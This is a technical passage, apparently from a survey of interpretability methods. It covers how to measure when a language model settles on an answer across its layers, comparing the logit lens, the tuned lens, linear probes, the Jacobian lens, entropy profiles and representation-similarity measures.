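A lead can last through the layers and still depend on incidental details of the prompt, such as the order of the options. Suppose "B" for Canberra leads from layer 20 onwards, but when Sydney moves to the end of the list, Sydney's letter leads from layer 20 instead. Each lead is stable across layers, but the model has given different answers to the same question. Conversely, a model might choose Canberra under all 24 orders of the four options even though the leading option changes several times across the layers in every run.

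When comparing orders, researchers need to track each option by its content, not its letter. They can then report how often each option wins and how much its settling layer varies. Hu and colleagues named both options in their prompts about capital cities, ran each prompt in both orders, and averaged every measure over the two. Averaging balances out any advantage for the option listed first, but it can hide how large that advantage is. Settling layers of 3 and 7 would average to 5, the same as if both orders had settled at layer 5.

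Rewording the question provides a similar test. In either case, the extra runs do not count as extra questions. A hundred questions in four orders give 400 curves, but the curves for one question are likely to resemble each other. To estimate uncertainty, a researcher should therefore resample whole questions, keeping each question's four curves together.

With fixed weights and a fixed prompt, a forward pass normally involves no random choice, so rerunning it with a different seed should give the same curve apart from rounding. Geiping points out that rounding can still change discrete readouts in models that run at low precision, for example when other texts share the same batch. These changes matter most when two candidates are almost tied. The seed has more effect when it influences which worked examples appear in the prompt, what reasoning the model generates before the answer, or how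 a tuned lens or probe is initialized. The seed used to train the model itself may also matter, but testing that requires several separately trained models.

### How large a lead noise can produce

A fixed threshold of 1 logit is a guess. Agarwal and colleagues treat leads of less than 2 logits as noise, but the size of a meaningless lead may vary with the model, the layer and the lens. A noise baseline measures that size directly.

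One check is to score candidates that label none of the options, such as "J", "K", "L" and "M" in the Canberra prompt. If "K" leads the other three, the cause has nothing to do with capital cities. For the real candidates, researchers choose which curve to follow by looking at the last layer, which guarantees that the curve ends above zero. They have to choose the winner among "J" to "M" the same way, then trace its lead backwards. If such leads often last from layer 5 of 8 to the output, settling at layer 5 is weak evidence that the model has chosen an answer.

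Unused letters may understate the noise, because the real labels appear in the prompt and attention can raise their scores. A researcher can keep the real labels by shuffling the model's final answers between questions, leaving out pairs with the same answer. For example, if the model chose "D" on a chemistry question, the researcher might follow "D" in the Canberra prompt. If "D" leads by 0.5 at layer 10 as often on these mismatched questions as on questions that the model goes on to answer with "D", that early lead does not predict the output. Shuffling is less useful near the last layer, where the mismatched letter must score below the model's final answer.

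A baseline can also be used to set the threshold, for instance at the lead that only 5% of the irrelevant candidates exceed at a given layer. Checking many layers makes false alarms more likely. If the errors at 36 layers were independent, 84% of pure-noise curves would exceed a 5% threshold at one or more layers. This particularly affects the first layer in front, because a single false lead is enough to set it. The settling layer is less affected because it requires an unbroken run of leads.

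### Entropy, which needs no list of candidates

All the measures based on leads require a researcher to name the candidates. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Lens*, avoid this by computing the entropy of the full lens distribution at each layer:

$$H_\ell = -\sum_i p_{\ell,i} \ln p_{\ell,i}$$

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and ln k when k tokens share it equally, so the maximum for Llama 3.1's 128,256-token vocabulary is about 11.8. Ali and colleagues call the sequence of values across layers an entropy profile. They interpret a rise as "expansion" of the set of candidate next tokens and a fall as "pruning" of that set.

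To check this interpretation, they counted the tokens in the smallest set that held 60% of the probability. In four Llama and Gemma models, changes in entropy had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in the size of this set. The sets from consecutive layers also shared many tokens. The check supports entropy as a rough count of the tokens that the lens ranks highly, though it inherits any errors in the lens.

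Entropy cannot show which candidate is ahead. If the probabilities of "A" and "B" go from 70% and 30% to 30% and 70%, the lead reverses but entropy stays at 0.61. Low entropy also does not mean that one answer leads. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), early layers raise the answer labels to the top of the vocabulary ranking, and deeper layers choose among them. If four labels come to share all the probability equally, entropy falls from as much as 11.8 to 1.4, even though no label leads.

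*LogitTrace* (2025) looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training. It computes the probability of the most likely digit and the entropy over the ten digits only. This excludes irrelevant tokens but again requires a list of candidates.

Entropy profiles differ more between model families than between sizes within a family. In a study of 12 models, Ali and colleagues found that entropy started high and fell gradually in GPT models. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell at the end. The low start is not good evidence of an early decision, because the logit lens is often unreliable in the first layers.

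The paper also tested whether the layers with large entropy changes matter for answers to MMLU questions. For each question, the researchers skipped the layers with the largest rises in entropy, the layers with the largest falls, or randomly chosen layers. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping the layers with the largest rises also reduced accuracy more than skipping those with the largest falls, but the reverse was true in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. These layers are clearly important, but the test does not show that this is because they widen the set of possible tokens. They may matter simply because they add large vectors to the residual stream, and skipping random layers does not control for that.

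### Measuring what each layer adds

Hu and colleagues use summed entropy and the layer of its steepest fall among their measures for predicting how people perform on the same tasks. They also propose "boosting" measures, which look at the vector a layer adds and not at the running total. These need a named correct answer and a named wrong one. The researchers apply the lens to the added vector and read off the logits c and w of the two answers. The boosting score is

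$$S = \frac{(c - w) + (|c| - |w|)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first bracket measures how far the layer favours the correct answer. The second measures whether the layer acts mainly on the correct answer or on the wrong one. A layer with c = 2 and w = 0.5 scores about 2.1. A layer with c = 0 and w = −1.5 favours the correct answer by the same 1.5 logits but scores zero, because it lowers the wrong answer without raising the correct one. Hu and colleagues did not observe layers that only lowered the wrong answer.

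Three numbers summarise the layers' scores. BoostAUC+ adds up the positive scores, BoostAUC− adds up the sizes of the negative ones, and BoostLayer is the layer with the highest score. Both sums can be high even when the lead at the output is small, if some layers boost the correct answer and others boost its rival.

The distinction between boosting and suppression depends on where zero lies on the logit scale. The two example layers differ only in that both logits are 2 higher in one than in the other. If every other token's logit shifted by the same amount, softmax would give identical probabilities for both layers, yet only one would count as boosting. Measuring logits relative to the vocabulary average would fix this, because a constant added to every token's logit would cancel out.

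## Tuned lenses, linear probes and the Jacobian lens

Errors in a readout carry over to any stability measure computed from it. The logit lens reads every layer the same way, whereas tuned lenses, linear probes and the Jacobian lens use a separate map for each layer. These three methods differ in what researchers fit the map to, so the answer read from the same hidden states can look settled with one method and unsettled with another.

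### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts an affine map in front of the logit lens. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

$$p^{\text{tuned}}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

According to *Tuned Lens*, the documentation for the accompanying software, the map is necessary because representations may rotate, stretch or shift from layer to layer. The matrix $A_\ell$ can undo a rotation or a stretch, and the constant $b_\ell$ can undo a shift. The map for one layer has 590,592 parameters in GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 entries, and 16.8 million in a model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries.

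To fit the map, researchers run the model on ordinary text with its weights frozen and minimise the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p^{\text{tuned}}_\ell) = \sum_i p_{\text{final},i} \ln \frac{p_{\text{final},i}}{p^{\text{tuned}}_{\ell,i}}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If the model's output gives "B" 90% and "A" 10% while the lens gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.37. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so when the model answers wrongly, fitting moves the lens's prediction towards the wrong answer.

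*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) compared the two lenses on GPT-2 Small over 204,800 tokens of encyclopedia text. The table gives the share of positions where each lens's top token matched the next token in the text.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

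At layer 11, the last layer, both lenses give the model's output. The gap between them is widest at layer 6. Accuracy climbs fastest at layers 7 to 9 under both lenses, so the choice of lens changes the height of the accuracy curve more than its shape.

Balogh also recorded when the tuned lens first ranked the correct token top. It did so at some layer for 47% of tokens, but the model's final output was correct for only 39% of all tokens. For about 8% of tokens, then, the correct token ranked top at some layer but not in the output. So a tuned lens can still show reversals, even though it is trained to match the final output at every layer.

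The tuned lens's gains at early layers may reveal little about individual prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found that the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. When they removed the constant $b_\ell$, the tuned readout became nearly identical to the logit lens's. The constant is the same for every prompt, so at those layers the tuned lens had mostly learned which tokens are common.

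In the Canberra prompt, the constant adds $(w_B - w_A) \cdot b_\ell$ to the gap between "B" and "A" before the normalisation rescales it. If that number is negative, it favours "A" on every question. The usual correction for label preferences mostly removes this effect.

### How a tuned lens can run ahead of the model

A more serious objection is that the matrix can do a computation that the model itself does only in a later layer. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a planet that it describes without naming. After layer 12 the hidden state contains a component for Mars and nothing about red, and layer 15 turns Mars into red. In the training text, states with the Mars component often come before the output "red". The best affine map therefore sends the Mars direction to the red direction, and the lens shows "red" at layer 12.

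Gurnee and colleagues observed this pattern on a two-step question of the same kind. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers went on. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. "Mars" appeared lower in its ranking at some layers, below predictions of the output. Barez and colleagues also note in their survey that the learned maps may hide intermediate steps.

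As a result, leads measured with the tuned lens tend to start too early and last too long. If "A" is ahead at layer 12 in the coordinates of the unembedding, but states like this one usually end in "B", the tuned lens will show "B". An early settling layer means that a linear map can predict the answer from that layer, though the model may not yet have taken the step that produces the answer.

Two findings limit the objection. Belrose and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on the tuned lens's output also influence the model's output, so the map draws on information the model uses, even if it reaches the answer at an earlier layer than the model does. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested language models on sequences generated by hidden Markov models, random processes whose true next-token probabilities are known. Tuned lenses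 at intermediate layers came closer to those probabilities than the model's final output did, even though they were trained to match that output. A lens that only copied the output could not have been more accurate than it. Either later layers distort a better estimate, or the affine map is too simple to reproduce the output's errors.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* also argues that a lens trained on the model's output cannot learn information beyond what the model has already computed. The Mars example is compatible with this, because everything needed to predict "red" is present at layer 12, but the lens does not show how many steps the model still has to compute.

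The opposite error occurs when the remaining steps are not linear. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which looks for attention heads that fetch information from a prompt, points out that a head may write a vector that favours the answer only after a later multilayer perceptron transforms it. Such a head scores low under both the direct readout and the tuned lens, but activation patching can distinguish it from a head that has no effect.

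A lens trained on ordinary prose may misestimate the gap between "A" and "B", because such text contains few positions where the next token is an option letter. A researcher who wants to compare letters should check the lens's divergence from the model's output on multiple-choice prompts as well as on held-out prose.

### Linear probes

A linear probe drops the unembedding and learns its own scoring rule:

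$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(V_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell)$$

The matrix $V_\ell$ has one row for each label. With four options and hidden states of 4,096 entries, the probe has 16,388 parameters, about a thousandth as many as a tuned lens. Researchers collect hidden states at the answer position, label each one, and choose $V_\ell$ and $c_\ell$ to minimise the average of $-\ln q_{\ell,y}$, where y is the label. They usually add a penalty on large weights.

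A probe's accuracy on its training questions means very little, so only its accuracy on held-out questions counts. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can split 4,097 points into two groups in any way, unless the points lie in a special arrangement. A probe trained on a few thousand questions could therefore fit random labels.

A probe's test accuracy can also mislead when versions of the same question appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose the dataset contains five rewordings of the Canberra question, all with "B" as the correct option. A random split will probably put some in each set. The probe can then learn to predict "B" for prompts about Australia and score well on the test versions without using any information about the model's answer. Because the topic is often readable from early layers onwards, accuracy rises early and stays high, just as it would if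 the model had made an early, stable decision. Keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the split prevents this.

Probing the vector at the final "(" before the first layer is a simple way to check for bugs. At that point, the vector encodes only the token and, in some models, its position. If the model adds no position information at this stage, the vector is identical for every question, so a probe can do no better than always guessing the most frequent label, and a higher score suggests a bug.

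Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a test of how much a probe can learn by itself. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The language model can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them has memorised which word goes with which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, memorising could account for most of its success.

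In a multiple-choice version of this control, suppose each question gets a random letter and no question appears in both the training and test sets. The control probe should then score at chance, because nothing it memorised applies to the test set. This makes the control a good test for leaks between the two sets but a poor measure of memorisation. To measure memorisation, a researcher has to attach the random labels to something that recurs in both sets. For example, they could give each country a random letter and test the probe on new questions about the same countries.

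Probes also complicate the stability measures, because the scale of their scores is partly arbitrary. When a probe can separate its training data perfectly, larger weights always lower the training loss, and only the regularization penalty stops them from growing. A lead of 2 at layer 10 and a lead of 4 at layer 20 may differ only because the data at layer 20 were easier to separate. A fixed threshold of 1 logit then means something different at every layer. Held-out accuracy and probabilities calibrated on held-out questions are easier to compare across layers.

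Training a new probe for each layer can also hide changes in how the model encodes an answer. If the direction that encodes "B" turns between layers 10 and 20, separate probes will still decode "B" at each layer, but the layer-10 probe would fail at layer 20. The separate probes' success supports the claim that the label stays readable, while the layer-10 probe's failure rules out the stronger claim that its direction stays the same.

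### Probes for the correct answer and for the model's answer

A probe's labels can be either the correct options or the options the model chose. The two are easy to confuse because they are usually the same. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 held-out questions correctly. A probe that predicts the model's choice perfectly will also predict the correct option 80% of the time, even if it contains no other information about correctness.

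Predicting the correct answer differs from predicting the model's answer only on the 200 questions the model got wrong. If a probe trained to predict the correct answer picks the right option on 120 of them, the hidden states contain information about correctness that the model's output did not reflect, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* found for character counting. If the probe mostly picks the options the model chose, it has learned to predict the model's answers. Accuracy over all 1,000 questions cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers should report the probe's accuracy on the wrong answers separately.

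To study when a model settles on its answer, the appropriate label for a probe is the model's own choice. But a probe trained on this label resembles a small tuned lens, fitted to the chosen option instead of the whole distribution, and like a tuned lens it can predict the answer at a layer before the model has settled on it. Its baseline is also higher than 25% if the model favours one letter. If the model answers "A" on 40% of questions, a probe that always guesses "A" is right 40% of the time.

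A probe trained to predict the correct answer may disagree with the model's output, even at the last layer. It can favor "B" from layer 15 to the end while the model outputs "A". That lead is stable, but it reflects the label the probe was trained to predict and isn't evidence of which answer the model preferred.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses neither labels nor the model's predictions as a target. It asks how a small change to the hidden state would change the final states. A Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities: each entry gives the change in one entry of the output vector per unit of change in one entry of the input vector. For layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues define

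$$J_\ell = \underset{x,\; t,\; s \ge t}{\mathrm{mean}} \;\; \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here L is the last layer, x is a sequence of text, t is the position of the changed state, and s is the same position or a later one. They average over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. The readout multiplies the hidden state by this average before applying the model's usual last steps:

$$p^{\text{Jac}}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

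If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate a state's general tendency to make the model output a word from effects specific to one prompt.

The fitting requires no training steps, but it does require many derivatives. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that each sequence needs one forward pass, plus one backward pass for every entry of the hidden state. After that, a reading takes a single matrix multiplication. They also found that the published code differs slightly from the formula. The code sums over later positions instead of averaging, which gives more weight to early positions because more text follows them. It also skips the first 16 positions of each sequence, where hidden states have unusual statistics.

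*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes a token's score as an inner product between the hidden state and a direction for that token. The gap between two candidates follows directly:

$$z_{\ell,B} - z_{\ell,A} = \frac{(w_B - w_A) \cdot \Gamma J_\ell h_\ell}{r}$$

Γ is the diagonal matrix of the normalisation's gains, and r is the root mean square of $J_\ell h_\ell$. The logit lens measures the state along the same direction at every layer, whereas the Jacobian lens adjusts the direction for each layer without using the final answer to do so.

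In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts fall into three stages. In about the first third of the model, they are noisy and mostly make no sense. From roughly 38% to 92% of the depth, they are concepts related to the task. In the last few layers, they switch to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether the early readouts are noisy because there is nothing to read or because the lens fails to read what is there.

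Both boundaries affect stability measures. A lead that first appears at 38% of the depth may only show where the lens begins to work, and a reversal near 92% may reflect a change in what the lens is reading. On the Canberra prompt, the four letters might separate only near 92%, even if "Canberra" had led "Sydney" through the middle layers.

*U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study uncertainty, reads every model at two-thirds of its depth. Fixing the layer in advance prevents choosing the one that happens to give the best result.

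### Why a high Jacobian score is not a preference

The average covers later positions as well as the current one. For a state in the middle of a 128-token sequence, the formula covers about 64 target positions, only one of which produces the next token. A high score therefore means that the state tends to make the model output the word, now or later. The word could be the answer, a step toward it, or something mentioned only to be rejected.

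In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. At a position in the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at some layers, "seven" at later ones, and the rest of "crookedly" in the last layers. Nine is just the value of 3², and nothing suggests that it was ever the model's leading answer. But a researcher who had chosen "nine" and "seven" as candidate answers would have recorded a reversal.

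Just mentioning a word can raise its score. While models copied text, a concept appeared in the readout most often when they were told to think about it, less often when they were told to ignore it, and almost never when they were given no instruction. The Canberra prompt names Sydney as an option, so "Sydney" may score highly for that reason alone.

The lens carries some information about preference. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At the position just before the name, they compared the lens scores of ten possible items with the model's output logits. The two rankings were usually highly correlated, and more so at later layers. The order of the candidates at the answer position can therefore be informative, but a researcher has to show that it reflects the question.

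A control question can help show whether a lead for "Canberra" reflects the answer. If the prompt instead asks for Australia's largest city, with the same four options, a lead that reflects the answer should shrink or reverse. A lead that stays the same comes from something the two prompts share. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a variant of the lens fitted only to the present position. This variant is closer to measuring what the model will say next, but it loses much of the lens's advantage. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, such variants beat the logit lens only mildly in the paper's tests.

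Those tests used six kinds of prompt in which the model had to work out a known concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the next token. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept more reliably than the logit lens on all six, and the tuned lens did worse than both. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the two kinds of prompt where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction.

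The ranking changed when the task was to match the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network. This second comparison is more relevant to a study of which candidate the model will output.

### Replications, variants and a mathematical account

An attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. On 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens gave the model's own next token a worse median rank than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Fitting it to 150 sequences instead of 30 barely changed the result. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the typical rank in the early layers of GPT-2 Small from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still much worse than the logit lens's rank.

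This part of the failure matches the original paper, where the Jacobian lens was also the worst at predicting the next token. In the GPT-2 tests, the lens also did worse on the five tokens after that, which is harder to dismiss because its average includes later tokens. However, those tests did not cover unstated intermediate steps, where the original paper reported the lens's advantage. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models contain the structure they found in large ones.

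Work on larger models has gone better. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports a successful replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted to just 25 sequences. The review says false positives are still to be expected, and recommends using the lens more to suggest hypotheses than to confirm them. A reader's comment on the review describes using a released lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data and a simple word-frequency method scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the reader had set in advance. A lens reading of a multiple-choice question needs a similar baseline, such as how well the prompt's wording alone predicts the model's answer.

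The R-lens keeps the Jacobian lens's formula but changes the backward pass. It treats the scale of each normalisation as a constant, replaces the curved activation function with a fixed multiplier, and divides the gradient equally between the two branches that a gated multilayer perceptron multiplies together. These rules stop errors from building up as the derivative is computed back through many layers. In larger models, but not the smallest ones, the R-lens shows relevant words at earlier layers than the Jacobian lens does. On a prompt about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, for example, "basketball" appears at layer 4 instead of layer 20. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides both lenses for models from Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-122B.

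The R-lens result suggests that at least some of the early noise comes from the Jacobian lens itself. It also means the first layer in front can move by 16 layers without any change in the model.

Another variant, the J++-lens, sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each, and combines the eight matrices with learned weights. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the weights are learned from tasks with a known intermediate step. For example, a question might ask how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, where the intermediate step is identifying the heart. This training makes the lens better at showing intermediate steps, but it requires labels again. If the J++-lens then shows an intermediate step on a similar task, the result is partly due to the fitted weights.

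Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, asked what the average derivative estimates. They treat the average of the present and later final states as a function f of the hidden state h, and compare the average Jacobian with the slope of the best linear fit. If hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the two are equal:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\, \mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

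A one-dimensional example shows why the condition matters. Let f(h) = h³. If h is always −1 or 1, the best line through the data has slope 1, but the derivative 3h² equals 3 at both points. If h follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the slope of the best line and the average derivative are both 3. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian states were largest in the early layers, which is another possible explanation for the noise there.

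The result seems to conflict with *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which explains why the Jacobian lens shows intermediate steps better than a fitted regression. The review argues that a regression captures everything that tends to accompany a state, including what later layers will compute from it, while the derivative describes a change too small to trigger that further computation. If the two slopes were equal, this difference would disappear.

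In real models, the regression and the derivative can still differ for at least two reasons. Hidden states are not exactly Gaussian, and the final state depends on other positions as well as on h. A regression can use h to predict what attention will later bring in from those positions, while the derivative holds them fixed. The tuned lens also has a different target, the next-token distribution, and a constant term that the Jacobian lens lacks.

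Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the derivative's size. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a nearby one, especially in later layers, so the current token has more weight in the average than its share of positions would suggest. Other pairs involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, many others. With all pairs included, the lens showed the intended concept in an average of 18.7 places per prompt. This rose to 22.1 when they used only the 20% of pairs with the largest derivatives, and fell to 16.5 when they used only the top 1%. The choice of pairs therefore affects how persistent a concept looks.

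### What each instrument can miss and what it can add

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses agree almost completely in the last few layers of Sonnet 4.5. Disagreements about when a candidate answer takes the lead therefore concern the earlier layers, where each lens makes its own kinds of error.

| Instrument | Fitted to | Can miss | Can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Answers stored along other directions than the final layer's | A label preference caused by mismatched coordinates |
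| Tuned lens | The model's final distribution | Intermediate steps and temporary leads; answers that need non-linear processing | The final answer before the model has produced it; a constant preference for common tokens |
| Probe for the correct answer | Correct options | The model's own preference when it is wrong; labels stored non-linearly | Facts or topics memorised from the training questions |
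| Probe for the model's answer | Options the model chose | Temporary leads of other options; choices stored non-linearly | A prediction of the choice from the topic or a letter bias |
| Jacobian lens | The model's average derivatives | Early-layer content; concepts without a single-token name | Words the model might say later, intermediate values and options the prompt merely mentions |

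## Similarity between hidden states at the answer position

Lenses and probes turn a hidden state into scores for the candidate answers. Researchers also compare hidden states directly with each other, which requires neither an unembedding nor a list of candidates. Three different comparisons go by the name of representation similarity:

- Each layer with the next, on the same prompt. A sudden drop in similarity marks a layer that changes the state a lot, possibly because the answer arrives there.
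- Each layer with the last, on the same prompt. High similarity from layer 20 onwards could mean that the model has its answer by then and later layers make only small adjustments.
- A correct answer with a wrong one, at the same layer. The researcher adds "Canberra" to one copy of the prompt and "Sydney" to another, then compares the states at the end. Low similarity could mean that the model tells the right answer from the wrong one.

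All of these readings depend on what counts as high or low similarity, and the raw numbers are a poor guide to that.

### Why raw cosine values mislead

Most studies use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and each has length √101, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting the part they share, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal. If every state at some layer has a 10 in its first entry, two states can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.99 even if they are otherwise unrelated.

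In real models, a single entry of the hidden state can dominate the cosine. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured the average cosine between randomly paired tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. At layer 11 of XLNet, the average was 0.98, and one entry out of 768 accounted for over 99% of it. In XLNet's last layer, removing one entry almost completely changed which pairs looked similar. But the entries that dominated the cosine were not the ones that affected the models' predictions most when each was set to zero in turn. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found an even higher average cosine in Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state along the text instead of using attention. The final states for ten sentences, on subjects from cats to quantum mechanics, had an average cosine of 0.9999.

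### What a running sum does to neighbouring layers

Adjacent layers have a further reason to look alike, since each state is the previous one plus an update. If the update is orthogonal to the residual stream and r times as long, then

$$\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

An update a tenth as long as the stream gives a cosine of 0.995, and one three tenths as long still gives 0.96. The ratio r also tends to shrink with depth, because even orthogonal updates lengthen the stream, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out. Suppose the stream starts at zero and every layer adds a vector of the same length, orthogonal to all the others. For layers i < j,

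$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \sqrt{i/j}$$

Layers 31 and 32 then have a cosine of 0.98, although their updates have nothing in common.

In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) found adjacent-layer cosines above 0.95 in the later middle layers of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They classified those layers as "idle" because they took the high similarity to mean that the layers add little new information. But in the example with equal, orthogonal updates, every layer from the 11th onwards would also have a cosine above 0.95, even though each one adds as much as the first.

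In practice, layer updates do get smaller relative to the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B their relative size drops sharply around the middle of the network and rises in the last few layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that later updates also point increasingly in the stream's direction, which further raises the cosine similarity between hidden states. But when Csordás and colleagues skipped layers one at a time, they found that layers in the second half were about as important for the current prediction as those in the first. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, so these layers seem to work on the output fairly independently of one another.

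Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, removed single layers from three models to test whether the similarity between a layer's input and output indicates the layer's importance. Layer 16 of OLMo barely changes the direction of its input, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. Across layers and tasks, the correlation between how much a layer changed the state's direction and how much accuracy fell without it was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. They also proved that, for any dataset without duplicate inputs, one can construct a transformer with perfect accuracy whose least active layer changes the state's direction by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose accuracy falls to zero without that layer. The construction works because later layers amplify the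 small change.

An adjacent-layer curve can still suggest which layers to examine. If the cosine at layer 22 for the Canberra prompt is well below its usual value at that layer for other questions, the hidden state changed direction more than usual there. The candidates' scores before and after layer 22 can show whether that change concerned the answer.

### Centring and random pairs

The two-vector example suggests removing the shared part before comparing states. Centring does this by subtracting the average state at a layer from each state at that layer. The average has to come from many prompts, because subtracting the mean of just two different vectors always leaves two opposite vectors. For example, the mean of (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) is (10, ½, ½), and subtracting it leaves (0, ½, −½) and (0, −½, ½).

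The choice of prompts to average over also determines which shared content the subtraction removes. Subtracting the average over a thousand exam questions leaves the topic of Australia in the Canberra state. Subtracting the average over the 24 orders of the Canberra options removes the topic and keeps whatever depends on the order, including the letter that the model is about to output. Timkey and van Schijndel also recommend dividing each entry by its standard deviation, so that an entry with very large swings cannot dominate the result. With both steps, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements of word similarity.

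The alternative is to leave the states alone and subtract the cosine that unrelated states would have:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\mathrm{adj}}(u, v) = \cos(u, v) - \mathrm{mean}_{\,\text{random pairs}} \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

This baseline has to be computed separately for each layer. Shao and colleagues compared states at the last prompt position for randomly paired questions in the same language and found that similarity follows a U-shaped curve, falling towards the middle layers and rising again near the output. A raw similarity curve for any other kind of pair would partly reflect this U shape.

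Subtracting the baseline makes random pairs average 0, but the highest possible score still depends on the baseline. Two identical states get an adjusted score of 0.01 in a layer where random pairs average 0.99, and 0.60 in one where they average 0.40. An adjusted similarity that grows from layer to layer may therefore reflect a falling baseline. Dividing the adjusted score by one minus the baseline would give identical states a score of 1 in every layer, but it would also magnify small errors where the baseline is close to 1.

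Neither remedy corrects for the running sum. In the example of equal updates, if the updates vary independently from question to question, the centred states at layers 31 and 32 are still almost parallel because the later state contains the earlier one.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for comparing network layers, works on a whole set of questions at once. Let H and H′ hold the states from two layers, with one row per question and the mean of each column subtracted. In its linear form,

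$$\mathrm{CKA}(H, H') = \frac{\lVert H'^{\top} H \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^{\top} H \rVert_F \; \lVert H'^{\top} H' \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when questions with similar states at one layer also have similar states at the other. If a layer rotated every state by the same quarter turn, cosines between the old and new states could all drop to zero, but CKA would stay at 1 because the questions keep their positions relative to each other.

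That property is a drawback when studying answers. A layer could flip each state's component along the direction that separates "B" from "A" in the logit lens. The lead would then reverse on every question, but CKA would still be 1, because a reflection preserves all distances between states. CKA also produces one number for the whole set of questions, so it cannot show at which layer the model's answer settled on Canberra.

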